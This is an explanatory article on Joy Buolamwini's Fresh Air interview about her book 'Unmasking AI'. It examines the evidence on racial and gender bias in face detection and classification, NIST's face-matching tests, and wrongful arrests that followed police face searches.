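# Joy Buolamwini's 2023 Fresh Air interview on "Unmasking AI"

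## What Buolamwini said on Fresh Air, and the demonstrations she began from

Joy Buolamwini is a computer scientist who studies how well face-analysis software works on different people. She earned her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded the Algorithmic Justice League, an organization that uses art and research to draw attention to the harms of artificial intelligence (AI). On November 28, 2023, the NPR program *Fresh Air* broadcast Tonya Mosley's interview with her. Random House had published her book, *Unmasking AI*, on October 31. President Biden had met with Buolamwini and other experts that summer and issued an executive order on AI about a month before the broadcast. In the interview, she argued that AI systems reflect the priorities and prejudices of the people who build them, and already do serious harm without being superintelligent.

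The program's archive lists the interview under *Joy Buolamwini*, at just under 44 minutes. The full transcript is harder to find because it is on a page titled for the episode's other segment, Fresh Air's *Remembering First Lady Rosalynn Carter* (2023). The program warns there that transcribers work on a rush deadline and that the audio is the authoritative record. For example, the transcript has Mosley referring to Buolamwini's "MIT thesis mythology," where she presumably said "methodology." NPR's editors also made a shorter web version with edited highlights, which WHYY published as *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*.

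Mosley opened with the incident that started Buolamwini's work, when a face tracker kept missing her until she put on a white mask. Buolamwini then discussed the history of film and the different tasks that face software performs. They talked about people arrested by police after a false match, and about software that mistakes dark-skinned women for men. After a clip of Buolamwini's 2019 testimony to the House of Representatives, they discussed consent on the tax authority's website and at airport checkpoints. In the more personal middle of the interview, Buolamwini said that she had gone to MIT to build "cool future tech" and had not wanted the burden of pointing out racism and sexism, and that she rehearsed her tone so that audiences would not dismiss her as an angry Black woman. They then discussed her poetry, regulation, her message to Biden and the stereotypes in AI-generated pictures.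 Near the end, Mosley asked whether she feared that AI would destroy humanity, and Buolamwini responded by talking about harms already under way. She closed by advising listeners to ask why their workplace, hospital or school had adopted an AI system and whether it does what people expect of it.

### The Aspire Mirror

In the fall of 2015, Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, was taking a course called Science Fabrication, in which students turned ideas from science fiction into objects. She proposed a mirror that would show people their reflection with something inspiring, such as a lion or a quotation, laid over the face. Her web page for the project, *Aspire Mirror*, dates the proposal to October 6 and lists the parts: half-silvered glass, a computer monitor, a Logitech webcam and Beyond Reality Face, a software package for detecting and tracking faces. The software was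 meant to keep the overlay on the face as the head moved.

On air, Buolamwini said the software did not detect her face "that consistently." She gave a fuller account in an essay for a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican Centre in London, now online as Google Arts & Culture's *Joy Buolamwini*. One night she came back from a party with a white Halloween mask and kept working. As a last resort she put the mask on, and the tracker detected her and the mirror showed her as a lion. When she took the mask off, the tracker lost her again. The mirror worked almost at once for lighter-skinned colleagues, and she used a lighter-skinned volunteer to demonstrate the project. She told Mosley that the episode had reminded her of *Black Skin, White Masks*, a book about people who change themselves to fit a dominant group, and that she had not expected to act it out so literally.

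Before attributing the problem to bias, Buolamwini asked herself whether it was just her face, the lighting or the angle, and Mosley recalled that other people had blamed the camera and the poor light. These suspicions were reasonable, since *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022) found that detectors pick out brightly lit faces looking straight ahead more easily than dim ones or profiles. The colleagues' turn at the mirror was a rough control for this because they used the same equipment, but Buolamwini does not say how many attempts there were or whether everyone sat in the same light. The mask is a weaker control than it looks because it changed not only the color of what the camera saw but also the shape, the shine and the contrast around the eyes.

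In *Code4Rights, Code4All*, a 2016 TEDx talk, Buolamwini described other failures like this. As an undergraduate at Georgia Tech, she worked on a robot that was supposed to play peek-a-boo but could not find her face, so she borrowed her roommate's. Later, a start-up in Hong Kong demonstrated a robot that worked on everybody in her tour group except her. Back at MIT, she reused the mirror's code for a project that let people paint walls by moving their faces, and other darker-skinned people had trouble with it too, so the problem was not peculiar to her face. But the Hong Kong developers told her that they had used the same software as her Georgia Tech robot, and the wall project shared its tracker with the mirror, so these incidents are fewer independent tests than they seem. Buolamwini used the shared software to argue that bias spreads as fast as people can download a file.

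A single demonstration like this can show that face trackers don't work on everyone, but not how often they fail or why. In the talk, Buolamwini said that developers train a detector on example faces, so a face very different from those examples is harder to detect. In the essay, she wrote that the mask was "a closer fit" to what the system had learned. Her explanation is plausible, but she doesn't report in either place that she looked at the images the tracker's developers used.

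Dooley, Wei and colleagues later tested six face detectors, including three sold by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022). They used more than five million images, nearly all of which they had degraded with blur, noise or similar effects. The detectors made more errors on faces that were darker-skinned, dimly lit, older or masculine-looking. These results partly support both Buolamwini and the people who blamed the lighting. However, the researchers scored each detector against its own output on the clean image, so a face that a detector missed in both the clean and degraded versions did not count as an error. They also did not examine what caused the disparities.

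In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) came closer to identifying a cause. They labeled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex, trained a detector on them, then retrained it with one group left out at a time. The detector did notably worse on Black faces, and leaving Black people out of the training set widened the gaps between groups more than leaving out any other ethnic group. This is the mechanism Buolamwini had proposed, observed in one recent model. However, a single person labeled all the images, about 71% of the dataset is White, and the results cannot show what went wrong in a different program in 2015.

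### The coded gaze and the Shirley card

Buolamwini said the mirror was her first encounter with what she now calls the coded gaze. She introduced the phrase to Mosley as related to the male gaze and the white gaze. It refers to how people with power over a technology's design build their own preferences, priorities and sometimes prejudices into it. She had used the phrase more loosely before, for algorithmic bias in the 2016 talk and, in a 2018 op-ed for *The New York Times*, for the priorities and prejudices, conscious or not, of the people who design AI systems.

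The version of the claim that Buolamwini gave on *Fresh Air* needs more evidence than the one in her talk. Anyone with a set of photographs can measure whether software does worse on dark-skinned faces, but showing that it does worse because of who had the power to shape it requires knowing something about how people made their decisions. Buolamwini drew on the history of photography for that evidence.

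Buolamwini said that film manufacturers optimized their product for light skin, calibrating its chemistry against the "Shirley card," a picture of a white woman named Shirley. People who did not look like Shirley came out badly. The manufacturers changed the chemistry when chocolate companies complained that they could not tell milk chocolate from dark, and furniture companies that the grain of mahogany was getting lost. Darker-skinned people, she said, got "a little bit of a windfall" from the change. She concluded that the earlier results were partly due to who was "thought worthy of being seen," and not only to the limits of the technology.

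Most of this is accurate, but Buolamwini conflated the calibration of prints with the chemistry of the film. Lorna Roth, a communication scholar at Concordia University in Montreal who spent years interviewing people at Kodak and in television, explains the difference in ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016). Laboratories used the cards to calibrate prints, adjusting exposure and skin tones as the pictures came off the machine. This meant that technicians set their printers for white skin, as Roman Mars and Kai McNamee explain in 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards*. The film had a separate bias, because Kodak's chemists had designed the emulsion, the light-sensitive coating, to favor lighter skin. No printer setting could restore detail that the film had not captured. Buolamwini's conclusion is still correct, since the cards and the film favored the same people.

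Citing Kodak executives, Roth also confirms the complaints about chocolate and furniture, and dates them to the mid-1960s and 1970s. Parents had complained earlier about the school graduation pictures Kodak took in Rochester, New York, in the 1950s. In these pictures, darker children's faces lost their features whenever they shared a frame with lighter classmates. Kodak's staff discussed the problem, but the company adjusted the film for its professional clients and for other commercial reasons, including a wish to enter the Japanese market, which Fuji dominated.

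Roth is milder than Buolamwini about motive. She told NPR, in a report on KALW (2014), that camera buyers in the 1950s were mostly white and that the company presumably saw no need to cater to a wider range of skin tones. In her essay, she doubts that the designers were racist and suggests that they had given race little thought. Her account fits Buolamwini's definition of the coded gaze well enough, because that definition requires only the designers' priorities and includes prejudice only in some cases.

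The school pictures are also relevant to the dispute over lighting. When the Rochester photographers took each child alone, they could adjust the light, and the results were much better. In the group picture, light that suited some children would have ruined the image of others, because the film's range was too narrow to capture both. Lighting and design are therefore not really competing explanations, because how much light a face needs depends on what the designers had in mind. The same could be true of a webcam and a face tracker. Roth's essay in ZUM includes a direct precedent from 2009, when customers discovered that a Hewlett-Packard webcam with face tracking followed light-skinned faces but did not respond to dark-skinned ones.

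### Four things software does with a face

Mosley asked about two types of facial recognition, and Buolamwini described four tasks in response. Face detection means deciding whether an image contains a face, and her example was the mirror. Software can also guess an attribute of the face, such as whether it is male or female. In face verification, or one-to-one matching, the software checks whether two images show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. Face identification, or one-to-many matching, means searching a collection of faces for a match to one image, and her example was Tom Cruise being spotted in a crowded airport in *Mission: Impossible*.

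*Facial Recognition Technologies*, a 2020 primer for lay readers by Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, explains how each task can go wrong in different ways. A detector can miss a face or mark something that is not a face. A verification system can match two different people or fail to match two pictures of the same person. In identification, the person in the picture may not be in the collection, so the right answer may be "none of the above." The primer also lists angle, blur and partly hidden faces as reasons detectors miss people, and presents evidence that some detectors do poorly on darker skin.

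The mask story is about detection, as Buolamwini said on air, but people keep telling it as a story about recognition. In the introduction, Mosley described a "facial recognition software program" failing to detect Buolamwini, and NPR's web editors kept the phrase. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes her sitting "in front of a facial recognition system, unrecognized." Buolamwini contributed to this herself when she said in the 2016 talk that she had built the mirror with "generic facial recognition software."

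The distinction matters because the errors hurt people differently. A detector that misses a face doesn't produce a suspect. For a computer match to lead police to arrest the wrong person, the software has to find the face and then match it to somebody else. The mirror is therefore not direct evidence about false matches, though most such systems detect faces first, and Dooley and colleagues expect bias in detection to affect the later steps. Buolamwini has a legal reason to prefer the loose usage. In *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), her written testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights, she argued that rules covering only verification and identification would leave a loophole for software that sorts people by skin tone or facial hair without naming them.

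### From metrics to a poem

By 2018 Buolamwini had published Gender Shades, a test of commercial software that guesses gender, and academics had received it well. She also wanted to reach elected officials and ordinary people, who do not read such papers. A chapter of her book, published online by Literary Hub as *AI, Ain't I a Woman?*, describes how she tried to do so. She began with the cast of the film *Black Panther*. She and her research intern, Deborah Raji, ran the actors' pictures through five companies' systems, and IBM's system estimated that Angela Bassett, then in her late fifties, was between 18 and 24. Colleagues smiled, but Buolamwini decided that superheroes were too far from everyday life.

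So she turned to women she admired. *AI, Ain't I A Woman?* (2018) names Sojourner Truth, Ida B. Wells, Shirley Chisholm, Michelle Obama, Oprah Winfrey and Serena Williams. Buolamwini searched online for widely used pictures of them, and Raji ran the pictures through systems that included IBM's, Amazon's and Microsoft's. The software labeled Williams "male." It found a "toupee" on a school-aged Obama and no face in a picture of the young Winfrey. Google's system returned "gentleman" for Truth, whose 1851 speech gave the piece its name. Buolamwini drafted a script for an explanatory video, and a teaching assistant in a film class asked whether she had considered a poem. In the finished video, she recites a poem over screen recordings of the companies' public demos.

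She told Mosley that she wanted to move from "performance metrics to the performance arts," so that people could feel what a misclassification is like. In her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022), she called this method an evocative audit. It lets an audience witness a system failing on particular people, and it needs what she calls a counter-demo, a recorded failure to set against the polished demonstrations companies use to sell their products. An algorithmic audit is an outside test of a system's error rates, broken down by group. She presents the two as complements, each with its own limitations and risks.

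The poem's obvious limitation is that its examples were selected. Buolamwini said she was "collecting examples to show the limitations." Companies similarly collect examples of success, and nobody can calculate an error rate from either collection. Some of the pictures were also hard cases. Sojourner Truth died in 1883, and a photograph of her differs greatly from the snapshots that such products usually process. Still, the labels are real outputs from systems on public display, and the people labeled had already endured this kind of insult from other people.

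Buolamwini said that the mood in a room shifts when she performs the poem and that she sometimes hears a gasp. The defense ministers of every EU country saw it before a discussion of lethal autonomous weapons. She said that companies had changed how they develop AI systems, and that some had cited the poem and other work by the Algorithmic Justice League as an influence, but she did not name the companies on air. The poem came out shortly after Gender Shades, whose results she had sent to the companies she tested, so it is hard to tell how much the poem contributed to any change.

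## Tests of face analysis and image generators

Before she made the poem, Buolamwini had measured how often gender classification software guesses a person's gender wrong. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products and counted errors separately for darker- and lighter-skinned women and men. Her co-author, Timnit Gebru, worked at Microsoft Research, and one of the three products was Microsoft's.

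### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru needed a new set of photographs because the existing sets contained so few darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government test set meant to be geographically diverse. The two researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because many of the legislators were women and the populations lie near opposite ends of the range of human skin color. A surgical dermatologist gave each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker." They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and used two gender categories because the products did.

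In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the percentage of each group that each product labeled with the wrong gender.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
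| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

(The paper defines these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them the share of each label that was wrong. The counts add up only if they are the share of each group that the software mislabeled, and the researchers discuss them that way.)

Buolamwini (2019) told a House committee in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that the error rate reached 47% when she divided the women more finely by skin type, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two possible answers.

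Microsoft's product shows how an average can hide this. Its overall error rate was 6.3%, or about 80 mistakes in 1,270 portraits. About 271 of the portraits showed darker-skinned women, and the product got 20.8% of those wrong, which comes to about 56 of the 80 mistakes. Darker-skinned women were therefore a fifth of the people in the test but accounted for 70% of the errors. The product made no mistakes on the roughly 385 lighter-skinned men.

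Face++ mislabeled the gender of more than a third of the darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of the darker-skinned men, its best result for any group. It seems to have tended to label darker-skinned faces male, since a product that could not make out dark faces would have done badly on both groups.

Poor photographs could have explained the errors, as with the mirror. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and high-resolution and the members had a wide range of skin tones. Microsoft's product made no errors there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it mislabeled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Face++ mislabeled 36.0% of them and IBM 33.1%. The comparison group is small, since only 91 of the 437 South African members had lighter skin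 and about 27 of those were women, but one or two faces could not account for gaps this wide. Bad exposure of dark skin is not a good explanation either, because it would have affected the darker-skinned men too.

### Why the products failed

On air, Buolamwini attributed the errors to datasets that did not represent everyone. Gender Shades could not test this because none of the three companies disclosed its training data. She could show that public datasets were skewed, since lighter-skinned people made up between 64% and 95% of each of the seven prominent ones listed in her testimony. The paper's claim about the role of skin was more qualified than the interview's. It suggested that dark skin might correlate with face shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the training data.

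IBM's product had the highest overall error rate, and a team mostly at IBM followed up with an experiment. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the set of portraits as closely as they could. They found that light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue. So they lightened or darkened the skin, left the rest of the face unchanged, and checked whether IBM's classifier gave a different answer.

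Changing the skin tone in a photo rarely changed the classifier's answer. When the researchers lightened the faces of 212 dark-skinned women with a simple brightness shift, the classifier corrected only 5 of its mistakes. With a more realistic method, it corrected 9. Darkening the faces of 296 light-skinned women produced no new mistakes with one method and 2 with the other. The realistic method did shift the dark-skinned women's scores slightly on average, so skin tone may have had some effect, but far too little to explain the gap.

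The team next suspected hair. Of the 33 dark-skinned women whom the classifier had mislabeled, 29 had short hair. Accuracy was 75% for dark-skinned women with short hair and 92% for those with long hair. But dark-skinned women still fared worst when the researchers cropped the hair out of the pictures, so the team concluded that hair was not the cause. This result is weaker than the one on skin, because IBM's product could not work on such tightly cropped pictures and the team had to train substitutes. The test therefore shows that a gap can arise without hair, but not how much hair affected IBM's product.

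Finally, they looked for the parts of a face that were enough on their own for a classifier to label it "female," and found the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with makeup. For this test they used another classifier, a simple one that they had trained on photographs of celebrities. Few celebrities resemble people such as Rwandan legislators, and celebrities wear more makeup in pictures than most people do.

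These experiments are stronger evidence against a popular reading of Gender Shades, that software cannot cope with dark skin, than against Buolamwini's explanation. Muthukumar and colleagues had hoped to build a classifier that ignored skin type and so needed less varied training data, but they ended up recommending data that varied in ethnicity, profession, culture and economic status. The detector that got worse on Black faces when its developers left Black people out of the training set also supports her explanation. Buolamwini had also told Congress in 2019 that nobody should assume inclusive data alone would close the gaps. On the evidence so far, "unrepresentative datasets" probably explain a large part of the gaps, provided that "unrepresentative" covers much more than color.

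### The follow-up and Amazon's objection

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, before publication. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a repeat of the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's was now about 1.5%, though IBM's was still about 17%. A company could in principle have rebuilt the set of portraits from the published description and tuned its product to them, so the improvement may be smaller on other faces.

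The follow-up also covered two companies that Gender Shades had not named. Amazon's Rekognition mislabeled 31.37% of the darker-skinned women, and the product of a smaller company, Kairos, mislabeled 22.50%. Neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Public embarrassment may well have led the companies named in Gender Shades to improve, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the paper when they announced their updates. But nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, without being named.

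*Fresh Air*'s introduction wrongly credits Buolamwini's MIT thesis with the finding about Amazon. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini, 2017), the master's thesis on which the paper is based, predates the test of Amazon by a year. In her testimony, Buolamwini correctly credits her "thesis and subsequent research."

Amazon was already selling Rekognition to police, and it objected at once. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, made several complaints:

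- The researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which matches faces and uses different technology.
- They had used a version that Amazon had since improved, in November 2018.
- They had not said what confidence threshold they used. Rekognition reports how confident it is in each answer, and Amazon advised police to rely only on matches scoring at least 99%.
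- Amazon's own test of gender classification, on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in accuracy.

Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reported her point-by-point reply. She argued that any system that analyzes faces needs testing for bias, and that police can use a guess at gender to narrow a search. She also said that customers do not always install the newest version, and that Amazon had not published enough about its test images for anyone to judge the result. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition told the website Gizmodo that it did not set a threshold at all.

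Amazon was right on the first point, that a bad gender classifier is not evidence of a bad face matcher. Wood reported that the matcher made no false matches when Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other images, but he did not report how many portraits there were or how many true matches the software missed at that threshold. This does not defend the gender classifier, which Amazon was also selling.

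The argument over confidence is harder to settle. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the same criticism as Amazon (ITIF, 2019). It cited IBM's repeat of the test on its own product, which found an error rate of 3.46% where the researchers had found 16.97%. (ITIF attributed the higher figure to the original study, but it comes from the follow-up and concerns darker-skinned women.) IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%, while the researchers had counted every answer. Both figures could be accurate, and which one matters depends on what a customer does with the doubtful cases. The lower figure also leaves out people who get no answer under a strict threshold. These would most likely be darker-skinned women, because IBM's product was least confident about them in 2017.

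### Tests of matching

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, ran the tests that Amazon had called for in its first complaint. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) opens with a similar complaint, that people kept citing studies of gender classification to criticize face recognition. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs from visa applications, border crossings and police files. It did not test Rekognition, which Amazon had said nobody could download for outside testing.

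Most of the algorithms worked better for some groups than for others. The largest differences were in false matches. In one-to-one comparisons, the false match rate often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good photographs, the rates were highest for people from East and West Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had higher rates than men, and children and old people had higher rates than young and middle-aged adults. The rate of the opposite error, failing to match two pictures of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

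In searches of 1.6 million US mugshots, NIST found more false matches for African American women. This is the result closest to Buolamwini's concern about police and to the pattern in Gender Shades. But for some developers' search algorithms, NIST could not detect a difference in false matches between groups, and these algorithms were also highly accurate. Such differences are therefore avoidable, and a buyer does not have to trade accuracy for fairness.

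The 2019 tests did not examine what caused the differences, but they offered a hint, since some algorithms developed in China had low rates of false matches on East Asian faces. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, attributes the differences to developers who trained their algorithms neither on diverse data nor to equalize the rates. The slides are also relevant to the dispute over lighting. Underexposed pictures of dark skin can make software miss a true match, but the differences in false matches appear even in well-lit, high-quality portraits, so better cameras will not remove them.

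According to the slides, some developers have reduced the differences since 2019, and leading algorithms are now very accurate, but their errors are still generally unevenly distributed. The slides compare false alarm rates, the share of searches for people not in the collection that still return a match. The rate for West African women is about 19 times the rate for Eastern European women in one example and no more than 3 times in another. In the most extreme example, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the European rate.

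These multiples depend partly on who was in the collection, which held 10,675 West African women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 94,115 East Asian women. A person is most likely to match falsely with somebody of the same sex and region, so West African women had fewer chances of a false match and East Asian women had more. NIST suggests dividing each rate by the size of the group for a rough estimate, which changes the factor of 19 for West African women to about 50 and the factor of 200 for East Asian women to about 60. The same algorithms could produce quite different multiples in a police force's own collection.

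### How small error rates grow in a search

The rates for single comparisons are tiny, and it is reasonable to wonder whether a tenfold difference between them matters. It does in a large search. Suppose that software compares one picture with each of N people, none of whom is the person in the picture, and that each comparison has a probability f of producing a false match. The probability that it correctly rejects all N people is (1 − f)^N, if the comparisons are independent. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

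P = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold for its table of false matches so that the overall false match rate is f = 0.00003. At that rate, P, the chance of at least one false match in a search of 10,000 people, is about 26%. For a group with a rate ten times as high, f = 0.0003, P is about 95%, and the expected number of false matches rises from 0.3 to 3. A rate low enough that a stranger could hardly ever unlock someone's phone can therefore make a false match close to certain in a search of a small town.

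This calculation assumes that everyone in the collection is equally easy to confuse with the person in the picture. NIST gives a toy example without this assumption. A collection contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and false matches happen only between people of the same sex. A comparison between two women is 100 times as likely to produce a false match as one between two men. About 18% of searches for women then end in a false match, against 0.8% of searches for men, even though the collection has fewer women.

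NIST also warns that some search algorithms do not follow this model. Some adjust each score according to the other scores in the collection, and others use an index to avoid most of the comparisons. Their false alarm rates may stay the same as the collection grows, so measuring them requires a separate test of the search. The model also does not describe a common kind of police search, in which the software has no threshold and always returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50. If the person is not in the collection, all 50 are wrong, whatever the person's race or sex. The outcome then depends on the people who review the list.

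### Image generators

Gender Shades and NIST tested software that analyzes pictures of faces. In the interview, Buolamwini also discussed image generators, and cited Bloomberg's 2023 test of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. Women made up about 3% of the judges in its images, compared with about a third of judges in the United States. She called this kind of output a "kaleidoscope of distortion."

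The phrase fits the result, since a program that matched the imbalance in American courts would have produced roughly ten times as many women. Still, 3% is not an error rate like those in Gender Shades, because no single picture of a male judge is a mistake. The right proportion of women depends on which country's judges the user has in mind and on whether a generator should copy the world as it is. Bloomberg's figure also describes one program in 2023, and newer generators have to be tested separately.

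## Wrongful arrests, face scans and consent

On *Fresh Air*, Mosley asked how software could lead police to arrest the wrong person. Buolamwini named four people who had been wrongly arrested: Porcha Woodruff, Robert Williams, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid. All four are Black, and in each case police had used face identification, or one-to-many matching. She gave two explanations: the software makes more errors on people who rarely appeared in its training data, and police rely too much on machines, even when common sense should make them look for somebody else.

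### Porcha Woodruff

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) recounts Woodruff's case in detail. On January 29, 2023, a man in Detroit reported a carjacking. He had spent part of the day with a woman he did not know, and after he dropped her off at a waiting car, a man got out of it and robbed him at gunpoint. The next day, a woman returned the victim's stolen phone to a gas station. The investigating officer, LaShauntia Oliver, took still images of her from the station's security video and asked the department's Crime Intelligence Unit for a face search.

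The still was low quality, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The search returned 73 candidates, at most one of whom could have been her. An investigator narrowed the list down to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. Judge Judith Levy found nothing in the record to show how the investigator had narrowed the list.

A detective then put Woodruff's picture in a set of six for the victim to view, using a 2015 mug shot instead of the photograph the search had found. The victim picked Woodruff and told Oliver he was sure. Police had another lead by then. The man they caught driving the stolen car had called the woman "Trinidad" and said they were Facebook friends. Oliver requested a warrant for Woodruff anyway, a captain and a prosecutor approved it, and a magistrate signed it.

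Officers arrested Woodruff on the morning of February 16, when she was eight months pregnant. Oliver realized at once that they had the wrong woman, because the woman in the video was not pregnant. Oliver told a superior, tried to reach the prosecutor's office and spoke to the magistrate, but testified that she could not disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff had contractions in custody. She got out that evening and went to the hospital. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) put her time in jail at 10 hours. The charges stood until March 7.

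Buolamwini remarked that she didn't know anyone eight months pregnant who was "jacking cars." But police suspected Woodruff of helping a male carjacker, and Levy saw no sign that Oliver knew about the pregnancy when she requested the warrant. Police had relied too heavily on the face search earlier, when they treated the victim's choice of Woodruff's picture as independent confirmation of the match. A witness guessing at random would pick any given picture out of six about 17% of the time. But a face search looks for similar faces, so even when it finds the wrong woman, she probably resembles the right one more than the other five do. An honest witness will therefore tend to choose her.

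The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made this argument to the court. Levy found the ACLU's points about the technology compelling but did not rule on them, because Woodruff's side had declined to adopt them. In August 2025 she ruled for Oliver. She called the arrest "troubling for many reasons," but saw no evidence that Oliver had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate.

### The other three

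Detroit police had made a similar mistake with Robert Williams, whom they arrested in 2020 for shoplifting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts how police ran a face recognition search on a poor surveillance image in which a shadow fell across the thief's face. They had no eyewitness, so they showed the video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who picked Williams from a set of photographs. Police did not check his alibi, and the police chief at the time later called the investigation "sloppy, sloppy investigative work."

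Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. It also accepted police rules on the technology that the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* calls the strictest in the country. Officers now need other evidence before they put someone identified by a facial recognition search into a lineup. Under an earlier policy change, they can no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on the search and the lineup.

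Dillon Reisman, a lawyer at the ACLU's New Jersey branch, recounts that in 2019 police in Woodbridge were looking for a shoplifter who had left behind a fake driver's license. An officer photographed the license and emailed the picture to investigators in New York State. One of them cropped it, altered it to make it clearer and ran a face search, which returned one possible match, Nijeer Parks. Within half an hour, a Woodbridge detective replied, "that's him." The shoplifter had also left fingerprints, a sneaker and a water bottle with his DNA on it, but police did not use them to check the match. Parks went to the station to clear his name and spent ten days in jail. New Jersey's request form for face searches carried a warning, in capitals, that a result was an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest.

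Randal Reid, who lives in Georgia, spent nearly a week in jail over crimes in Louisiana, a state he told the Associated Press he had never visited. The AP story, which Fortune (2023) carried two months before the Fresh Air interview, reported at least five Black plaintiffs with similar lawsuits. The Louisiana sheriff's office responsible later paid Reid $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

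### Cases since the interview

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In June, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reported 15 in ten states. Both counts are probably too low even for known cases. Kentucky is not among the ACLU's ten states, although police there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 after a face search.

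In one of the most widely reported cases, police arrested Angela Lipps, a white grandmother from Tennessee, in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She remained in custody until Christmas Eve. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes her $10 million lawsuit. According to her complaint, she had never been to North Dakota, and bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The complaint also attributes part of the delay during her nearly six months in jail to alleged probation violations in Tennessee, so the Federation oversimplifies when it attributes her time there to the face search.

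The software may not have made a mistake. Police in neighboring West Fargo had searched with the photograph on a suspect's fake ID, and Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that a person who uses a fake ID may not be the person in its photograph. If the forger had used a picture of Lipps, the software matched her correctly and only the detectives were wrong. Zibolski barred his officers from using other departments' face searches. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on December 2 that the city nevertheless denies all of Lipps's allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

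The Florida man in the ACLU's headline is Robert Dillon, a crabber whom police accused of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU represents him, so this account gives his side. A facial recognition search using grainy pictures returned Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant employee picked him out of a lineup. Police did not tell the judge that an employee had called the suspect a "regular," or that license plate readers had not recorded Dillon's car nearby. An ACLU lawyer told CBS News that such software produces a list of leads and cannot confirm anyone's identity.

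Osorio's lawsuit has produced the clearest ruling so far. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." He refused to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. Levy had written that Oliver would probably have received it, since she had no warning from earlier cases against relying on a face search. The two rulings are compatible because Oliver had a witness, while the detective in Osorio's case, according to the lawsuit, had only the match. A tainted lineup might therefore still protect an officer. The detective in Osorio's case denies wrongdoing, and Meredith has decided only that the case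 can proceed.

### Weighing the two explanations

The number of wrongful arrests in a group of people is roughly

W = N × f × m,

where N is the number of searches for suspects from that group, f is the share of searches that produce a false lead, and m is the share of false leads on which police make an arrest. Buolamwini's first explanation concerns f and her second concerns m. If f is three times as high for Black suspects, they will suffer three times as many wrongful arrests per search, even if the police are equally careless with everyone. If police checked every lead properly, m would be close to zero and the bias in f would matter much less.

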